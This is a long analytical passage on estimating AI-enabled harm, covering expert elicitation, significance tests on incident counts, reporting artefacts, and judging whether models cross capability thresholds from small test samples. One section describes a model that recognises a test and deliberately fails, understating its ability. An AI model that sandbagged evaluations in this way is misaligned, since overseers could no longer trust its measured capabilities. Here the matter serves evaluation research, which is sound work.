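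When records are this thin, researchers ask experts for estimates. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts to estimate separately the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. The baseline estimates cover attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity, using a structured procedure that lets them revise their answers after discussion. A computer then repeatedly draws one value from each range and multiplies them, which produces a spread of results.

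This gives researchers a number where they had none. It also shows where experts disagree, which is more useful than a dispute about whether the risk is "significant".

However, small errors in the factors can combine into a large error in their product. Suppose experts are 90% sure that each of their four estimates is within a factor of three of the true value. If the errors are independent, the 90% range for the product extends to a factor of nine in either direction. If the same misconception pushes all four estimates in one direction, the product could be 81 times too high or too low.

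Outcomes can't correct such errors quickly when events are rare. If one expert puts the chance of an attack at 0.3% a year and another at 3%, the chance of a decade without an attack is 97% by the first estimate and 74% by the second. A decade without an attack would therefore favour the first expert by odds of only 1.3 to 1. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have little data on realised harm to test their models against. Researchers can give experts practice questions with known answers, but someone who estimates ordinary cybercrime well may still be wrong about an attack nobody has carried out. Agreement between experts is also weak evidence, since they've mostly read the same papers.

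A forecast of a large change is easier to test than a forecast of a small one. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicted ten times the baseline damage and the yearly figures showed no effect, researchers would know to review the model. A forecast of 20% more damage would be much harder to refute.

### Testing for a change in counts

Suppose a database records five serious AI-assisted attacks in one year and ten in the next. If the underlying rate hasn't changed, each of the 15 attacks was equally likely to fall in either year, and the chance that ten or more would fall in the second year is 15%. This chance is called the one-sided *p-value*. Researchers usually want it to be below 5% before they call a rise real.

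| Events in the first year | Events in the second year | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 60 | 0.20 |

The first three rows all show a doubling, but the evidence for a real increase is stronger when the counts are larger. In the break-in case, shown in the last row, a rise from 50 to 60 could easily be chance, even with perfect records. Researchers would need almost seven years of data before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level. By then, criminals would have moved on to other models.

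A rise from five to ten is still about what one would expect if the rate had really doubled.

The test also assumes that events are independent, but attacks often aren't. If criminals broke into companies in campaigns of five, then 20 and 40 break-ins would be only four and eight campaigns, and the p-value would rise from 0.007 to 0.19.

Complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose by 17% in 2025, from about 860,000 to just over a million. With counts this large, random variation couldn't produce such a rise. But ruling out chance doesn't show whether more people became victims or a larger share of victims filed complaints.

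### When better records look like more harm

New reporting categories are the simplest source of false rises. In 2025, the FBI reported 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million. Its three-year tables for people aged 60 and over show 3,143 such complaints in 2025 and mark the category as "not captured" in 2023 and 2024. Reading those gaps as zeros would make AI-related crime appear to surge in 2025.

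Next year's figure will be comparable only if people report AI in the same way. A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions AI, whether or not AI made the crime possible. These complaints account for $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, which the FBI takes as a sign that many victims don't realise AI may be involved. If more victims learn to recognise AI, the count will rise even if criminals use it no more than before.

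Classification also affects the counts for long-standing categories. The centre gives each complaint a single crime type, so sorting complaints differently can raise the count for one type and lower it for another. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over went from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. Some of that rise may reflect a real increase in fraudulent messages, but the counts can't show how much.

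Totals can also miss most of the harm. The FBI recorded $32 million in ransomware losses for 2025 from about 3,600 complaints, or about $9,000 each. That figure leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims report no amount. If companies started to include those costs, recorded losses could multiply even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

Better detection can lead analysts to count events in the wrong year. Lukosiute and colleagues mention Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign that in some cases kept access to networks for up to five years before anyone discovered it. If better tools uncovered several years of intrusions at once, a count by date of discovery would jump and then fall. Counting by date of intrusion avoids the jump, but it undercounts recent years until investigators find the intrusions that are still hidden.

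Public databases of AI incidents have all of these problems. The AI Incident Database, which lists more than a thousand incidents, including alleged harms and near misses, accepts submissions from anyone and relies heavily on news coverage. The OECD's incident monitor uses software to find incidents in news articles. Both will record more incidents when journalists write more about AI, and neither records how many times people used AI without incident. Their entries are useful descriptions of what can go wrong, but an increase in entries is poor evidence that the event rate has risen.

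Laws also affect how many incidents get recorded. Starting in 2026, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. A change in the number of reports after that date would mostly reflect the new requirement, rather than a change in how often incidents happen.

Comparing severe and minor events can help separate real rises from better reporting. Suppose authorities already learn of 90% of attacks that shut down a hospital but only 10% of those that cost a small shop a few hundred dollars. Better reporting could multiply the recorded number of shop attacks several times, but could raise the number of recorded hospital shutdowns by no more than a ninth. If recorded hospital shutdowns double, most of the rise must be real.

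### Drift in control groups

Trials have a similar problem because the control group's resources change. In trials like the one with laboratory novices, the control group has only the internet. A few years ago that meant web pages, but search engines now give AI answers, so an "internet only" group can also get help from AI.

Suppose that 5% of novices succeed at a task using web pages, 8% using a search engine with AI answers, and 10% using a specialised model. An older trial that compared the model with web pages would report a risk ratio of 2, and a newer trial that compared it with the search engine would report 1.25. The model would appear to have become safer, although 10% of novices still succeed with it and people without it have become more capable.

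If only some people in the control group use AI, and it helps them as much as it helps the treatment group, then

measured increase = true increase × (1 − share of the control group using AI)

If 40% of the control group uses AI, a true gain of five percentage points shows up as three. Researchers who log what participants read can estimate this share and correct for it, if those who used AI would have benefited about as much as everyone else. They would still need nearly three times as many participants to detect the smaller difference with the same reliability.

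Blocking AI answers during the trial only partly solves the problem, because participants may have learned from a chatbot for years beforehand, and the web pages they find may be AI-generated.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy for drift is a control group whose resources are fixed at a set date, such as an archive of papers and web pages and a search engine without AI. Researchers could give other groups today's ordinary internet, the previous model or the new model, and set and mark the same task for everyone. In the example, the success rate would be 5% with the archive, 8% with the internet and 10% with the specialised model. Publishing all three rates would show both the small gain over today's internet and the doubling since the fixed date. But each extra group costs money, and splitting the same number of participants among more groups makes every comparison less precise.

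The equivalent for records of real events is to continue the old series after a definition changes. An agency can count events under both the old and new rules for a year or two to measure how much of the rise came from the new rules.

Pooling related types of event helps when each type is rare. If five types of attack each rise from four events a year to eight, the p-value for any one of them is 0.19. Together they rise from 20 to 40, and the p-value is 0.007. But if only one type doubles, the total goes from 20 to 24, with a p-value of 0.33, and pooling hides the change. As a compromise, a statistical model can estimate a separate rate for each type but pull the estimates towards their average, most strongly for the types with the fewest events. Researchers have to choose which types to pool before they look at the counts, because otherwise they can find a combination that shows almost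 any result.

Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that total damage is too uncertain to reveal a gradual effect of AI. They suggest watching a representative set of attacks for more specific signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, or changes in how many people scam operations employ. A standing panel would then judge whether damage from a type of crime had risen by, say, 20%. These signs could appear well before a change in the totals. But they are mainly evidence that criminals have adopted AI, and a gang that uses it to write the same messages with fewer staff may have no more victims than before.

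## Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold when its results lie close to it

A developer that has set a capability threshold has to decide from test results whether a model has crossed it. This is easy while models are far below the threshold. But when capability rises steadily and new models come out every few months, several in a row will usually score close to it.

On one of Anthropic's tests, a long virology task, a score above 0.8 counts as evidence that a model needs stronger safeguards. Five models released over eleven months all scored within 0.1 of that threshold. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 in May 2025, according to *Claude 4*, a primer on that generation of models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report Anthropic published with the model, lists scores of 0.89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.845 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.79 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview then scored 0.81,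 according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of its system card. The two newest models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, had the lowest scores.

Small gains can also add up even when none of them stands out. On a set of questions about creative biology, Anthropic reported scores of 0.41 ± 0.10 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.45 ± 0.08 for Opus 4, and treated the two as comparable. Later scores were 0.49 for Opus 4.1, 0.52 for Opus 4.5 and 0.60 for Opus 4.6. No step was larger than 0.08, but the total gain was almost 0.2. Anthropic warns that this kind of comparison can hide that a model has crossed a threshold, and doesn't use the test as strong evidence that a model is safe.

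### Exact intervals for ten attempts

If a model completes a task in three of ten attempts, its true success rate (the share it would complete in an unlimited number of attempts) could be well above or below 30%. The exact 95% interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from 7% to 65%. Three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 7%, and three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time if it were 65%. If the model fails all ten attempts, the interval runs from zero to 31%, which is the true rate p that solves (1 − p)^10 = 0.025.

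| Successes in ten attempts | 95% interval for the true rate | Example on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% | Kimi K3 |
| 2 | 2.5% to 56% | GPT-5.5 |
| 3 | 7% to 65% | Mythos Preview, April version |
| 6 | 26% to 88% | Mythos Preview, newer version |

The interval for three successes in ten attempts runs from 7% to 65%, which covers about two years of progress. Going from the bottom to the top multiplies the odds of success by 26, and the earlier estimate was that the odds on a given task grow about 4.5-fold a year. Large differences can still be clear from ten attempts. If Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview had the same true rate, a result of zero against six would occur less than 1% of the time. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview is less clear, because a gap like theirs would occur about 18% of the time if their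 true rates were the same.

Suppose the capability threshold is a true success rate of 20%. If a model succeeds in at least six of ten attempts, the whole 95% confidence interval lies above the threshold. Ten attempts are too few to show that the model is below it, because even with no successes the interval extends to 31%. A developer would need at least 17 attempts, all of them failures, to bring the upper end below 20%.

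### False alarms and missed crossings

A *false alarm* occurs when a test triggers safeguards for a model really below the threshold. A *missed crossing* occurs when a test fails to trigger them for a model above it. The table shows how often each error would occur with a threshold of 20%, for one model somewhat below it and one somewhat above it.

| Successes in ten that trigger safeguards | False alarm (true rate 10%) | Missed crossing (true rate 30%) |
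|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65% | 3% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 15% |
| At least 3 | 7% | 38% |
| At least 4 | 1% | 65% |

Moving the cut-off makes one error rarer and the other more common, but running more attempts can reduce both. With 100 attempts and a cut-off of 20 successes, each error would occur less than 1% of the time. Testing models closer to the threshold takes many more attempts. It would take about 600 to distinguish a true rate of 18% from one of 22%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a missed crossing.

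The best cut-off depends on how bad each error would be. A false alarm may delay a release and block legitimate researchers, while a missed crossing may leave a dangerous model without safeguards. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should apply safeguards whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 10%. Koessler and colleagues count how to handle uncertainty as one of the value judgements behind any limit on risk, so better statistics alone can't determine the cut-off.

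Anthropic accepted a greater risk of false alarms in one of its programming tests. The test could rule out a certain level of ability only if a model succeeded in fewer than 20% of attempts. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (interval 19% to 48%) and Claude Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 (interval 13% to 47%). Both intervals include 20%, but Anthropic counted both models as above the threshold and stopped using the test to rule out the ability.

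### A trigger based on the first success

Anterola and colleagues propose a common trigger for enhanced safeguards in cybersecurity. The trigger is met when a model's rate of completing The Last Ones is "distinguishable from zero", with the token budget and number of attempts fixed in advance. They require the lower end of the exact interval to be above zero so that the decision doesn't depend on one lucky run.

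This condition doesn't achieve that, because the lower end of the interval is above zero whenever there is at least one success. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of 0.25%. A model can therefore meet the condition with a single lucky run.

A rule triggered by a single completion can still be sensible, because a genuine completion proves that the model can complete the attack. Anterola and colleagues also prefer a yes-or-no condition because any specific rate, such as 5%, would have to be justified. But the number of attempts sets a rate anyway. A model has an even chance of triggering the rule if its true rate is 6.7% with ten attempts, or 0.7% with 100.

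A stricter rule would need a minimum success rate above zero, a confidence level and enough attempts. If the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to exceed 5%, a model would need at least three successes in ten attempts. GPT-5.5's two successes would not trigger the rule, but the three that AISI reported in a later count would. A model with a true success rate of 20% would meet this condition only 32% of the time. With 100 attempts, it would need at least 11 successes and would reach that number 99% of the time.

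### Anthropic's uplift trials

Results from trials with people are harder to interpret, because each participant is expensive and participants differ in skill. In the trials behind the ratios of 1.82 and 1.97, Anthropic asked experts with PhD-level training to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus, with or without help from a model. The Opus 4.5 system card lists two results that Anthropic had decided in advance to treat as important signs of increasing capability. One is the limit of twice the control group's score, and the other is an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, out of a possible 18, among the people who used the model.

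| Model | Time allowed | Average score with the model | Ratio to the control group | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.67 (later given as 0.61) | 1.97 | 5.8 (later given as 5.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | – | 6.6 |

Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 did better across a suite of other biology tasks. This need not mean that the newer model was less able, because the average scores rise in the same order as the time allowed, from two days to three to four. Dividing each group's score by that of its own control group should remove some of the effect of time, but the text of the Opus 4.6 card does not give this ratio.

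The change in Opus 4.5's reported score could also reverse its order with Opus 4. The original score of 0.668 and ratio of 1.97 imply a control average of about 0.34. If that average stayed the same, a score of 0.61 would give a ratio of 1.80, slightly below Opus 4's 1.82.

Anthropic's written description of the virology trial doesn't give the number of participants. To illustrate how much chance could matter, suppose each group had ten people and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15. A measured ratio of 1.97 would then have a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.7. That range includes Opus 4's result and values well above the cut-off of 2.

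In a separate trial, 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology wrote plans for new biological workflows. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, and scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With so few people, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that the models were equal.

As results approached one of its cut-offs, Anthropic consulted experts and lowered the limit for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, because it considered the new figure closer to what people would face in a laboratory. That may well be right, since even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. But *RSP Evaluations* reports that people using Mythos Preview later averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have met the original limit. The change made Anthropic less likely to conclude wrongly that a model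 had crossed the threshold, but more likely to miss one that had.

### Precautionary classification

Developers sometimes apply safeguards without concluding that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its High threshold in biology, but treated the model as High. It also treated GPT-5.5 as High.

Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, partly because of a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude. Each group had 8 to 10 participants, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). *Claude 4* gives average scores of 25% ± 13% without the model and 63% ± 13% with Opus 4, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic considered this too close to its limit of 2.8 to be conclusive.

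This was a reasonable reading of the trial. Even if the ± figures are 95% intervals, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4. That range includes Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70, so the trial alone is weak evidence that Opus 4 was more dangerous than Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without the extra safeguards. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines the link between such tests and real weapons, and questions whether Anthropic's evaluations supported its decision. But a precautionary decision needs less support than a finding of danger, because the developer only has to show that it can't rule the danger out.

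A precautionary decision can also leave the original question open for a long time. Almost a year later, in its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic still found it "hard to be confident" whether the model passed the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. More than a dozen experts had rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, and their median rating was 2, the level Anthropic had chosen as a meaningful sign of reaching that threshold. The company kept strong safeguards in place, and says it may analyse a threshold in less detail when it has already taken the necessary precautions. That makes sense for a release decision, but it gives outsiders less information to estimate how much the model raises the frequency of harm events.

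Anthropic has required less certainty to clear models at its upper threshold. It concluded that Opus 4.5 was below that threshold, although ruling out a crossing was "less clear" than it would have liked. In June 2026 it cleared Mythos 5, calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the system card. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with releasing Opus 4.6 under the existing safeguards but argued that Anthropic's process was breaking down. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends new tests for the upper threshold, larger trials with people and independent risk assessments.

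Anthropic's policy on automated AI research required a safety argument once a model could replace an entry-level researcher. The company promised to write a report meeting that requirement for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to decide repeatedly whether a model near the threshold had crossed it.

### Errors that more attempts can't fix

The exact intervals account only for chance and assume that the test brings out everything a model can do. Poor tools or instructions can keep a model from showing its full ability, which is called *under-elicitation*. The developer may then miss that the model has crossed the threshold, however many attempts the test includes.

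In a test of speeding up computer code, for example, Anthropic set a line at a 300-fold speedup, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set-up, more than twice its result with the standard set-up. The standard result was therefore below about 214-fold, and a developer that relied on it would have placed the model below the line.

A model that recognises a test may also perform worse than it could. Suppose a model can complete a task 30% of the time but recognises the test in half its attempts and always fails those. It will appear to succeed 15% of the time. After 1,000 attempts, the interval would be narrow, from about 13% to 17%, but would lie entirely below the true 30%. Anterola and colleagues suggest that such behaviour could explain the dip in Opus 4.6's trial results, though they have no direct evidence for this.

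Anthropic partly compensates by testing several versions of a model from different points in training and using the highest score. This makes missed crossings less likely but false alarms more likely. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 7% chance of at least three successes in ten attempts. If four equally capable versions are tested, the chance that at least one of them reaches three successes is 25%.

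### Safety margins and test frequency

A model that passes one test can become more capable before the next, as its developer trains it further or gives it better tools. If horizons keep doubling every 129 days, as they have recently, and each doubling multiplies the odds of success by 1.7, the chance of success on a given task would rise as follows.

| Time between tests | Growth in time horizon | A 5% chance becomes | A 20% chance becomes |
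|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 7% | 27% |
| 6 months | 2.7 times | 10% | 35% |
| 12 months | 7.1 times | 19% | 53% |

A safety margin is the gap between the level at which a developer acts and the level it wants to avoid reaching. To have safeguards in place before the success rate reaches 20%, a developer that tests every six months must act at about 10%. If it tested every three months, it could wait until about 15%. The margin also has to cover measurement error. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%, the developer would need 29 attempts with no successes, or 46 attempts with only one success.

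New models can improve by more than the average trend, so a developer should test after each major change as well as on fixed dates. It should choose the margin before it sees the results, so that it doesn't decide afterwards whether 2.53 is close to 2.8, or 1.97 to 2.

The testing budget also matters. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a theoretical model that describes a set of tests by how often it detects each level of danger. Bova extended this work by simulating tests every three months from 2025 to 2030, assuming that time horizons double about every seven months. The threshold was a horizon of 2^20 seconds, or about 291 hours. A fully funded test included tasks that the AI model had between a 10% and a 90% chance of completing. When money was short, the simulated evaluators dropped the hardest tasks first.

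Bova compared two ways of using the results. The first fits a logistic curve, as METR does, and estimates the horizon from it. The second adds up success rates, giving more weight to harder tasks, and compares the total with a fixed cut-off. With the logistic curve, the detection rate rose steeply around the threshold even after large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with close to a full budget. With smaller budgets, it detected the crossing late, and in a growing share of runs it missed the crossing entirely. Dropping the hardest tasks removes the ones that count most towards the score, so even a model past the threshold may be unable to reach the cut-off.

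Bova measured delay as the median extra time before detection, leaving out runs with no detection, so the delay alone understates the problem. The simulation also favours the logistic method because it generates the models' results from a logistic curve. With real models, a few failures on very short tasks can distort the fitted curve, as METR found with Opus 4.6. Time horizons are also growing faster now than the simulation assumed. If tests are three months apart and a crossing is detected one test late, the time horizon grows by about 0.7 doublings in the meantime at the recent pace, compared with about 0.4 at the pace Bova used.

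## Forecasting event frequency while capability and defences both improve

A forecast for the break-in case starts from last year's 1,000 attempts and 5% success rate, then applies the expected change in each factor. Suppose the time horizon of the models that attackers use doubles three times, which would take about 13 months at the recent pace. Suppose also that each doubling multiplies the odds of success by 1.8, towards the top of the 1.5 to 1.9 range that METR's measurements imply.

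Three doublings multiply the odds by 1.8³, or about 5.8. The chance of success rises from 5% to 23.5%, and 1,000 attempts lead to 235 break-ins instead of 50. If cheaper attacks also lead criminals to make 50% more attempts, the number rises to 352. But companies get better tools too, and if these halve the odds of success, the chance falls to 13.3% and 1,500 attempts lead to 200 break-ins, still four times the original 50.

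The table repeats the calculation for an easier attack that already succeeds half the time.

| Changes applied so far | Events a year, starting from 5% | Events a year, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 500 |
| Three doublings of the time horizon | 235 | 854 |
| 50% more attempts | 352 | 1,280 |
| Defenses that halve the odds | 200 | 1,117 |

The three doublings alone multiply the number of events by 4.7 in the harder case, where attackers started from 5%, and by 1.7 in the easier case, where they started from 50%. They still add more events in the easier case (354 against 185). The defence prevents roughly 150 to 160 events a year in both cases, which is 43% of the total in the harder case but only 13% in the easier one. Once an attack nearly always works, defenders have to cut its odds of success by much more than half to noticeably reduce the number of events.

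### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time from the 5% example, which ended with 200 events. The ranges are rough judgements of how wrong each input could be.

| Input | Range tried | Events a year | Multiple of the starting year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting success rate | 1% to 10% | 43 to 367 | 4.3 to 3.7 |
| Attempts after the change | 1,000 to 3,000 | 133 to 399 | 2.7 to 8.0 |
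| Number of doublings | 2 to 4 | 118 to 325 | 2.4 to 6.5 |
| Effect of defenses on the odds | Cut to a quarter, to no effect | 107 to 352 | 2.1 to 7.0 |
| Factor per doubling | 1.5 to 1.9 | 122 to 229 | 2.4 to 4.6 |

Of the inputs, the starting success rate has the most effect on the number of events and the least on how much that number grows. Growth depends mainly on the number of attempts, the number of doublings and the strength of the defenses. A forecaster with poor records could therefore be fairly confident, given the other inputs, that break-ins will roughly quadruple, but have little idea whether that means 40 break-ins or 400.

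For the attack that started at 50%, the number of attempts matters much more than capability. A fourth doubling would raise the final number of events by only 13% for this attack, compared with 63% for the harder one, while twice as many attempts would double the number of events for both.

The inputs can also all be wrong at once. The forecast ranges from about six events a year if every input takes its most favourable value to nearly 1,800 if every input takes its least favourable. Neither extreme is likely, but a forecaster needs to estimate how likely the results in between are.

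### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, a research organisation, published a method for this in December 2025. Murray and colleagues describe six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
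4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if a model reached a given score.
6. Combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values from the experts' ranges many times over.

For the break-in case, one draw might combine a 3% starting rate with four doublings and 1,200 attempts. If 8% of the draws produced more than 1,000 break-ins, the forecast would give that outcome an 8% chance. The simulation has to draw related inputs together, because if the same advance makes attacks both cheaper and more effective, independent draws will understate the chance of an extreme year.

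In a companion report, Murray and colleagues apply the method to nine cyberattack scenarios. They break each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and use scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as the indicators. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect for one scenario in two rounds, with a discussion between them. To cover all nine scenarios, the team also used language models prompted to act as experts, and one human expert checked the models' estimates for implausible values.

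The results suggest that the best AI systems at the time raised total risk above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated risk is much higher still for a system that could reliably complete every task in the two benchmarks. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. No single one of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase.

These results are opinions, mostly simulated ones. Murray and colleagues had human estimates of AI's effect to compare with the simulated ones in only one of the nine scenarios. In that scenario, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the humans but often predicted much smaller effects on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. The gap grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts were also less uncertain than the humans, especially about more capable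 AI, which is a bad sign in a subject with so little data.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish them so that other experts can challenge particular estimates.

### An estimate in dollars

Anterola and colleagues made a simpler calculation in July 2026, using a single value for each input instead of a range. They divided the baseline of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they assumed that a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview would lead to a certain number of extra attempts, and that a certain share of these would succeed. The table shows four of the ten kinds.

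| Kind of attack | Attempts before | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Loss per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.01 billion |

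The ten kinds add up to $67.9 billion a year, and 73% of this comes from attacks that need little skill, such as phishing and ordinary malware.

All of these inputs are the paper's assumptions. It sets the baseline figures for each kind of attack so that they add up to $500 billion, and it acknowledges that the large share from low-skill attacks is therefore a modelling choice and not a finding.

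The total also depends little on what the model can do. The 60% success rate for attacks on large companies comes from Mythos Preview's six completions in ten attempts at the simulation The Last Ones. If the model had never completed it, the total would still be $49.9 billion, so most of the estimate reflects assumptions about phishing and fraud, which the simulation doesn't measure. The simulation is also a questionable basis for estimating attacks on large companies, because nobody defends the simulated network. When Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimated chances of success for each phase of such an attack, they got a success rate of 8.4%. At that rate, the added harm from attacks on large companies would fall from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

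The total is also lower because the higher success rates apply only to the extra attempts, which assumes that criminals who were already active got no better. If AI raised the success of existing low-skill attacks and attacks on large companies to the same rates, the total would rise by $96.5 billion to about $164 billion.

The $67.9 billion also leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders. Anterola and colleagues expect defensive AI to be most mature against low-skill attacks, so they test the effect of offsetting part of the harm from those attacks. Offsets of 25%, 50% and 75% reduce the total to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion and $30.7 billion. Even a complete offset would leave about $18 billion from more skilled attacks. They describe their assessment of defensive AI's maturity as a judgement, and they have no measurement showing which offset is closest to the truth.

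### How much defenses have to improve

In the item response formula, the chance of success depends on the gap between the attacker's ability and the difficulty of the task. Better defences raise the difficulty, so the threshold rises while attackers improve. Coastal engineers face a similar problem when they decide how much higher to build a sea wall. *A simple technique for estimating an allowance for uncertain sea-level rise* (Hunter, 2012) calculates the *allowance*, the extra height that keeps the expected number of floods the same as before the sea rose.

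Hunter assumed that the frequency of floods falls exponentially with the height of the wall:

expected floods = e^((m − z)/k)

Here z is the height of the wall, m is the level the sea passes once in the period on average, and k sets how quickly floods become rarer as the wall gets higher. If the sea is certain to rise by 50 cm, raising the wall by 50 cm will keep the frequency of floods exactly the same.

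If the rise in sea level is uncertain, engineers have to raise the wall by more than the average projected rise to keep the expected number of floods constant. Suppose k is 10 cm and the sea is equally likely to stay level or rise by 20 cm. If engineers raise the wall by the average, 10 cm, floods will be 0.37 times as frequent as before if the sea doesn't rise and 2.7 times as frequent if it does. The average is 1.5 times the original frequency, because the bad outcome adds more floods than the good one removes. To prevent this increase, they would have to raise the wall by about 14 cm.

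For a normally distributed rise with standard deviation s, Hunter's result is

allowance = average rise + s²/(2k)

He applied this to records from 198 tide gauges. For a projected rise of 54 cm with a standard deviation of 17 cm, the average allowance was 69 cm, or 26% more than the projected rise. For a larger and more uncertain projection, centred on 1 metre, the allowance was 44% more than the projected rise. The UK's Met Office publishes allowances of this kind for 2040 onwards, so planners can use the method.

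The equivalent for cyberattacks is the reduction in the odds of success that would keep the number of harm events constant. When success rates are low,

required cut in the odds ≈ growth in the odds × growth in attempts

In the worked example, the odds grow 5.8-fold and attempts grow 1.5-fold, so defenders have to divide the odds by about 9. Halving them was far from enough. If there is also uncertainty about capability, so that two and four doublings are equally likely, a ninefold cut would leave about 28 break-ins in the good case and 87 in the bad one, an average of more than 57. Keeping the average at 50 would require dividing the odds by 10.4. (If attackers succeed more than half the time even after the defenses improve, the curve bends the other way and uncertainty about capability slightly lowers the expected number.)

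A software patch protects only the companies that install it, whereas a sea wall of uniform height protects the whole town. If half of all companies fix a flaw, attackers who choose targets at random will succeed half as often, but attackers who can scan for the flaw will target the other half, and their success rate may not fall at all.

### Patching, monitoring and restricted access in 2026

The public evidence from 2026 doesn't establish whether defenses are improving this quickly. AI has clearly become useful for finding flaws, the first stage of patching. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, a system of AI agents that found 203 confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. But the number of discoveries doesn't show how long it takes people to write the fixes and companies to install them, which has to happen before attackers find the same flaws.

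Anterola and colleagues calculate how well restricted access would have to work. They estimate the added harm under different terms of release, again using their own assumed values.

| Who can use the model | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with a downloadable copy | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
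| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

To bring the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to reduce criminals' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The low figure for vetted users assumes that vetting and monitoring cut low-skill criminals' exposure to 0.1% of the public level and state-backed attackers' exposure to 9%.

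An auditor could test these assumptions by measuring how often false identities pass the vetting, users get around monitoring and refusals, and criminals take over approved accounts. Anterola and colleagues note that such data may not be public for every case. Until developers publish it, outsiders cannot tell whether a restricted release reaches 1.5% or only 15%.

Developers' rules don't guarantee that access controls will tighten as models improve. After OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, it added safeguards and started a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, but its results triggered no requirement under Anthropic's policy because it had no threshold for cyberattacks.

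### Expert forecasts of biological harm

Forecasters have no yearly counts of biological attacks to start from, so they rely on expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the survey behind some of the forecasts mentioned earlier. Forty-six experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the "annual risk of a human-caused epidemic (causing >100,000 deaths) in 2028". They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had achieved particular results in the first quarter of 2026.

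| Assumption | Experts' median forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are protection against attempts to bypass a model's refusals and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts thought these would remove nearly 90% of the increase, provided that governments and companies put them in place.

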